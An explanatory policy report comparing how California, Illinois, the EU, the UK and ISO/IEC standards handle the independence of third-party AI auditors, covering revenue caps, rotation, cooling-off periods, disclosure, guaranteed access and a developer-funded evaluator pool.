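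The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own safety framework. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the models are safe, so it could truthfully report full compliance with a weak framework.

California's governor signed two related laws on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest and avoids operational or management dependence on the company it assesses. Applicants may charge market rates but can't accept fees that depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire one of these organizations, and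 the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

The second law, AB 1405, has more specific rules for individuals. From January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that companies need in order to comply with state AI law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't evaluate their own work or seek a job with the company during the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead. Auditors must list any accreditations they hold, but don't need one to register.

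AB 1405 arguably restricts auditors' advice less than the ISO/IEC standards do. The auditor's report must describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix each deficiency. If the developer adopts one, the same auditor may have to judge it the following year. The law bars auditors from evaluating anything they materially designed, but recommending a measure may not count as designing it. A UKAS assessor, by contrast, can't offer a specific solution.

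The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because they would give California its own auditing regime while international standards were still developing. SB 813 partly meets this objection by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing assurance standards where practicable.

Virginia has only commissioned a study so far. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, the Transparency Coalition says it expects the legislature to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on such bills.

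### The EU code and the UK roadmap

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to independent external evaluations unless they cannot find qualified evaluators. This exception could matter, because Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide do this work full time.

The EU code's glossary defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and being free from its control in reaching conclusions. The California legislature used very similar wording in SB 813, but left out "financial" and covered money separately. Under SB 813, an evaluator could get 60% of its income from one developer if it showed that this didn't affect its judgement, but it might have trouble qualifying as independent if it borrowed the developer's offices and computers, as METR did at Anthropic. Both arrangements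 look doubtful under the EU wording. But it isn't clear how much income amounts to dependence, and the code can hardly be meant to exclude every evaluator that charges a fee.

The British government has started by developing the AI assurance profession. Its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance commits £11 million to an innovation fund and sets up a consortium to prepare a code of ethics and a skills framework, according to *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026). Rules on independence would fit naturally in the code of ethics, which the consortium has yet to write.

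The table compares the ISO/IEC standards with the American proposals and laws.

| Rule | ISO/IEC standards | Brundage and colleagues | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on income from one client | No | Yes, at a level still to be set | No | No |
| Cooling-off period for staff | For former consultants, in ISO/IEC 17065 | Yes, in both directions | 12 months for the developer's former staff | No |
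| Public disclosure of conflicts | No general duty | Yes, in a register | No general duty, but designated organisations report relevant funding changes | Yes, in the audit report |
| Guaranteed access | No | Yes, deeper at higher levels | No, but the report must state any gaps | Yes |
| Payment by someone other than the developer | Not required | From AAL-3 | Not required | Not required |

### Whether the existing framework is enough

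Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI and so has a commercial interest, thinks the field of AI evaluation risks reinventing the auditing profession. He argues that any credible audit needs a specific claim, criteria to judge it by, evidence and an independent practitioner. Established standards already cover how to organise these, so in his view what AI lacks is criteria for judging how a system behaves.

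Brown defends ISAE 3000, a standard that accountants use for assurance work outside financial statements. He thinks it suits AI better than conformity assessment alone because it is based on principles and can handle novel claims. His main evidence is the audits of very large online platforms required by the EU's Digital Services Act. The European Commission based the audit method on ISAE 3000. Auditors could check the platforms' procedures well enough, but they struggled with the algorithms because hardly any criteria existed for judging what they did.

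One could make the same case for the three ISO/IEC standards. Their clauses on ownership, pay and outside pressure don't depend on whether the laboratory tests toys or AI models, so they could work unchanged once someone writes the test methods.

Accreditation already exists in parts of AI testing that have a settled method. NVLAP, the accreditation programme at NIST, has accredited the American laboratory iBeta to ISO/IEC 17025 for testing whether photographs, masks and similar tricks can fool biometric recognition. iBeta follows a published standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3. Anthropic also holds a certificate for its AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001, from an accredited certifier. But certifiers of management systems are accredited to a different standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and as Brown points out, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has governance procedures, not how its models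 behave.

However, the lack of shared test methods is also a problem for impartiality. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, published by Fathom, a sponsor of SB 813, quotes the evaluator Rumman Chowdhury as saying that she works with clients to define what counts as good "a hundred percent of the time". A toy maker, by contrast, can't negotiate the limit for lead with its laboratory. An evaluator that agrees a pass mark with a paying developer may give in to the developer before the test begins, and an assessor who checked every later step would find nothing wrong. Brown himself tells Fathom that independence is hard to keep if every firm invents its own tests.

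The existing impartiality clauses are a good base, but they need additions because AI evaluators have so few possible clients that they can't easily replace one, and they often have to write their own tests.

### Caps on revenue from one client

Brundage and colleagues note that in other fields, a firm's reliance on one client usually becomes a concern when that client provides 10% or 15% of the firm's yearly fees. They suspect that AI needs a higher threshold because there are so few frontier developers.

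For example, the hypothetical evaluator that gets €3 million of its €5 million income from Developer A would have to raise its total income to €20 million, without earning any more from Developer A, to bring that share down to 15%. It could then survive losing Developer A, though the loss would still be serious.

Most of the extra €15 million would have to come from auditing outside frontier AI, such as testing chatbots for banks, or from work other than auditing. Brundage and colleagues mention both possibilities. But other work can create new conflicts of interest. If Apollo sold its Watcher monitor to hundreds of companies, it would depend less on OpenAI for income but would have more to gain from finding faults in OpenAI's competing monitor.

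A cap also wouldn't reduce METR's dependence on developers for access.

### Rotation and cooling-off periods

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that evaluators stop working with a developer after a set period. None of the three ISO/IEC standards requires this. Rotation limits over-familiarity, which may have been part of the problem at BRE. Rotation also weakens the threat of losing a client, because an evaluator in its final year will lose the contract whatever it reports.

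If a developer had to change evaluators periodically, each new team would have to learn its systems from the beginning and might be less likely to notice a gradual change. With only three or four qualified evaluators, the first would also soon return, and expecting this might make it less willing to criticise the developer. Changing only the lead evaluator within the same organisation would preserve more knowledge, but it would only reduce the risk from personal friendships, since the organisation would keep the client.

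Cooling-off periods apply to people who move between a developer and an evaluator. Under AB 1405, someone who had material responsibility for the subject of an audit while working for the developer can't take part in the audit until 12 months after leaving. The waiting period doesn't apply to people whose work there was unrelated.

AB 1405 is weaker on auditors who go to work for companies they have audited. An earlier version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised, would have barred auditors from accepting a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bans job talks while the auditor is taking part in the audit, so an auditor could sign a mild report and contact the developer about a job a few days later. The ban is still stricter than METR's practice in November, which was to disclose such talks.

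Long cooling-off periods would shrink an already small pool of experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees work on narrow technical tasks as subcontractors, without leading the audit. This is a sensible compromise if the task has a checkable answer, but less so if the former employee must judge a safeguard that her old team built.

### Published conflicts and guaranteed access

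A public register would let readers look up an auditor's financial ties and former employers before deciding how much to trust a report. Illinois puts the disclosure of conflicts in the report itself, where more people will see it. But a reader who learns that an evaluator's husband works for the developer can't tell from that whether she was lenient, and may doubt her even if she wasn't.

Guaranteed access matters more for evaluators like METR because it reduces what a developer can take away. An accreditation standard can specify the terms an evaluator must put in its contracts, but it can't make a developer sign them. The Illinois law can compel access, since a developer that withheld necessary records halfway through an audit would be breaking the law. By contrast, Anthropic was free to drop a planned check during METR's assessment.

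The auditor's right of access has limits. The developer can insist that auditors read documents on its premises and take no copies, which is reasonable for secrets but slows the work. The developer also chooses its auditor each year, so an auditor that uses its access too eagerly may not be chosen again.

### A common fund that chooses the evaluator

Koivula and Tlaie's main proposal is that developers pay into a fund that would select and pay the evaluators. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that a leading company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. At Brundage and colleagues' prices, $10 million would buy up to ten AAL-2 audits.

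An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money. This is practical, but because the Forum represents the developers, it would need to stay out of choosing evaluators. Otherwise the developers would regain as a group the influence they had given up individually.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a similar system in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers randomly selected about half of 473 plants for a different arrangement, which lasted two years. These plants were randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool, and a second team repeated the measurements at a random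 sample of the plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and their plants polluted less.

This is much better evidence than there is for any of the other added rules. But the researchers changed the assignment, payment and checking at the same time, so the experiment can't show how well a fund would work alone. The checks were possible because a second team could put its own instrument in the same chimney. A second team could check an evaluator's score on a fixed set of tasks in the same way, if it got the same model. But nobody has a true value to compare with a judgement that a model is unlikely to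 escape its developer's control, so a fund couldn't easily pay evaluators for accuracy on the questions that matter most.

Brundage and colleagues mention other possible sources of payment, namely regulators, a levy on the industry, and insurers, which lose money if an evaluator understates a risk. They don't recommend any one model. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, suggests that public bodies broker the relationship between evaluators and developers, and that governments take a larger role where evaluators and developers both have poor incentives. A government that buys or promotes AI would then need its own safeguards against choosing evaluators that suit its interests.

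A fund also needs a way to secure access for its evaluators. Illinois guarantees access, but only to an auditor the developer has picked. Koivula and Tlaie's fund would pick the evaluator, but it would have no legal power to make a developer open its records. A law that combined the fund with guaranteed access would prevent developers from using fees or access to pressure evaluators, although they could still object to individual evaluators on security grounds.
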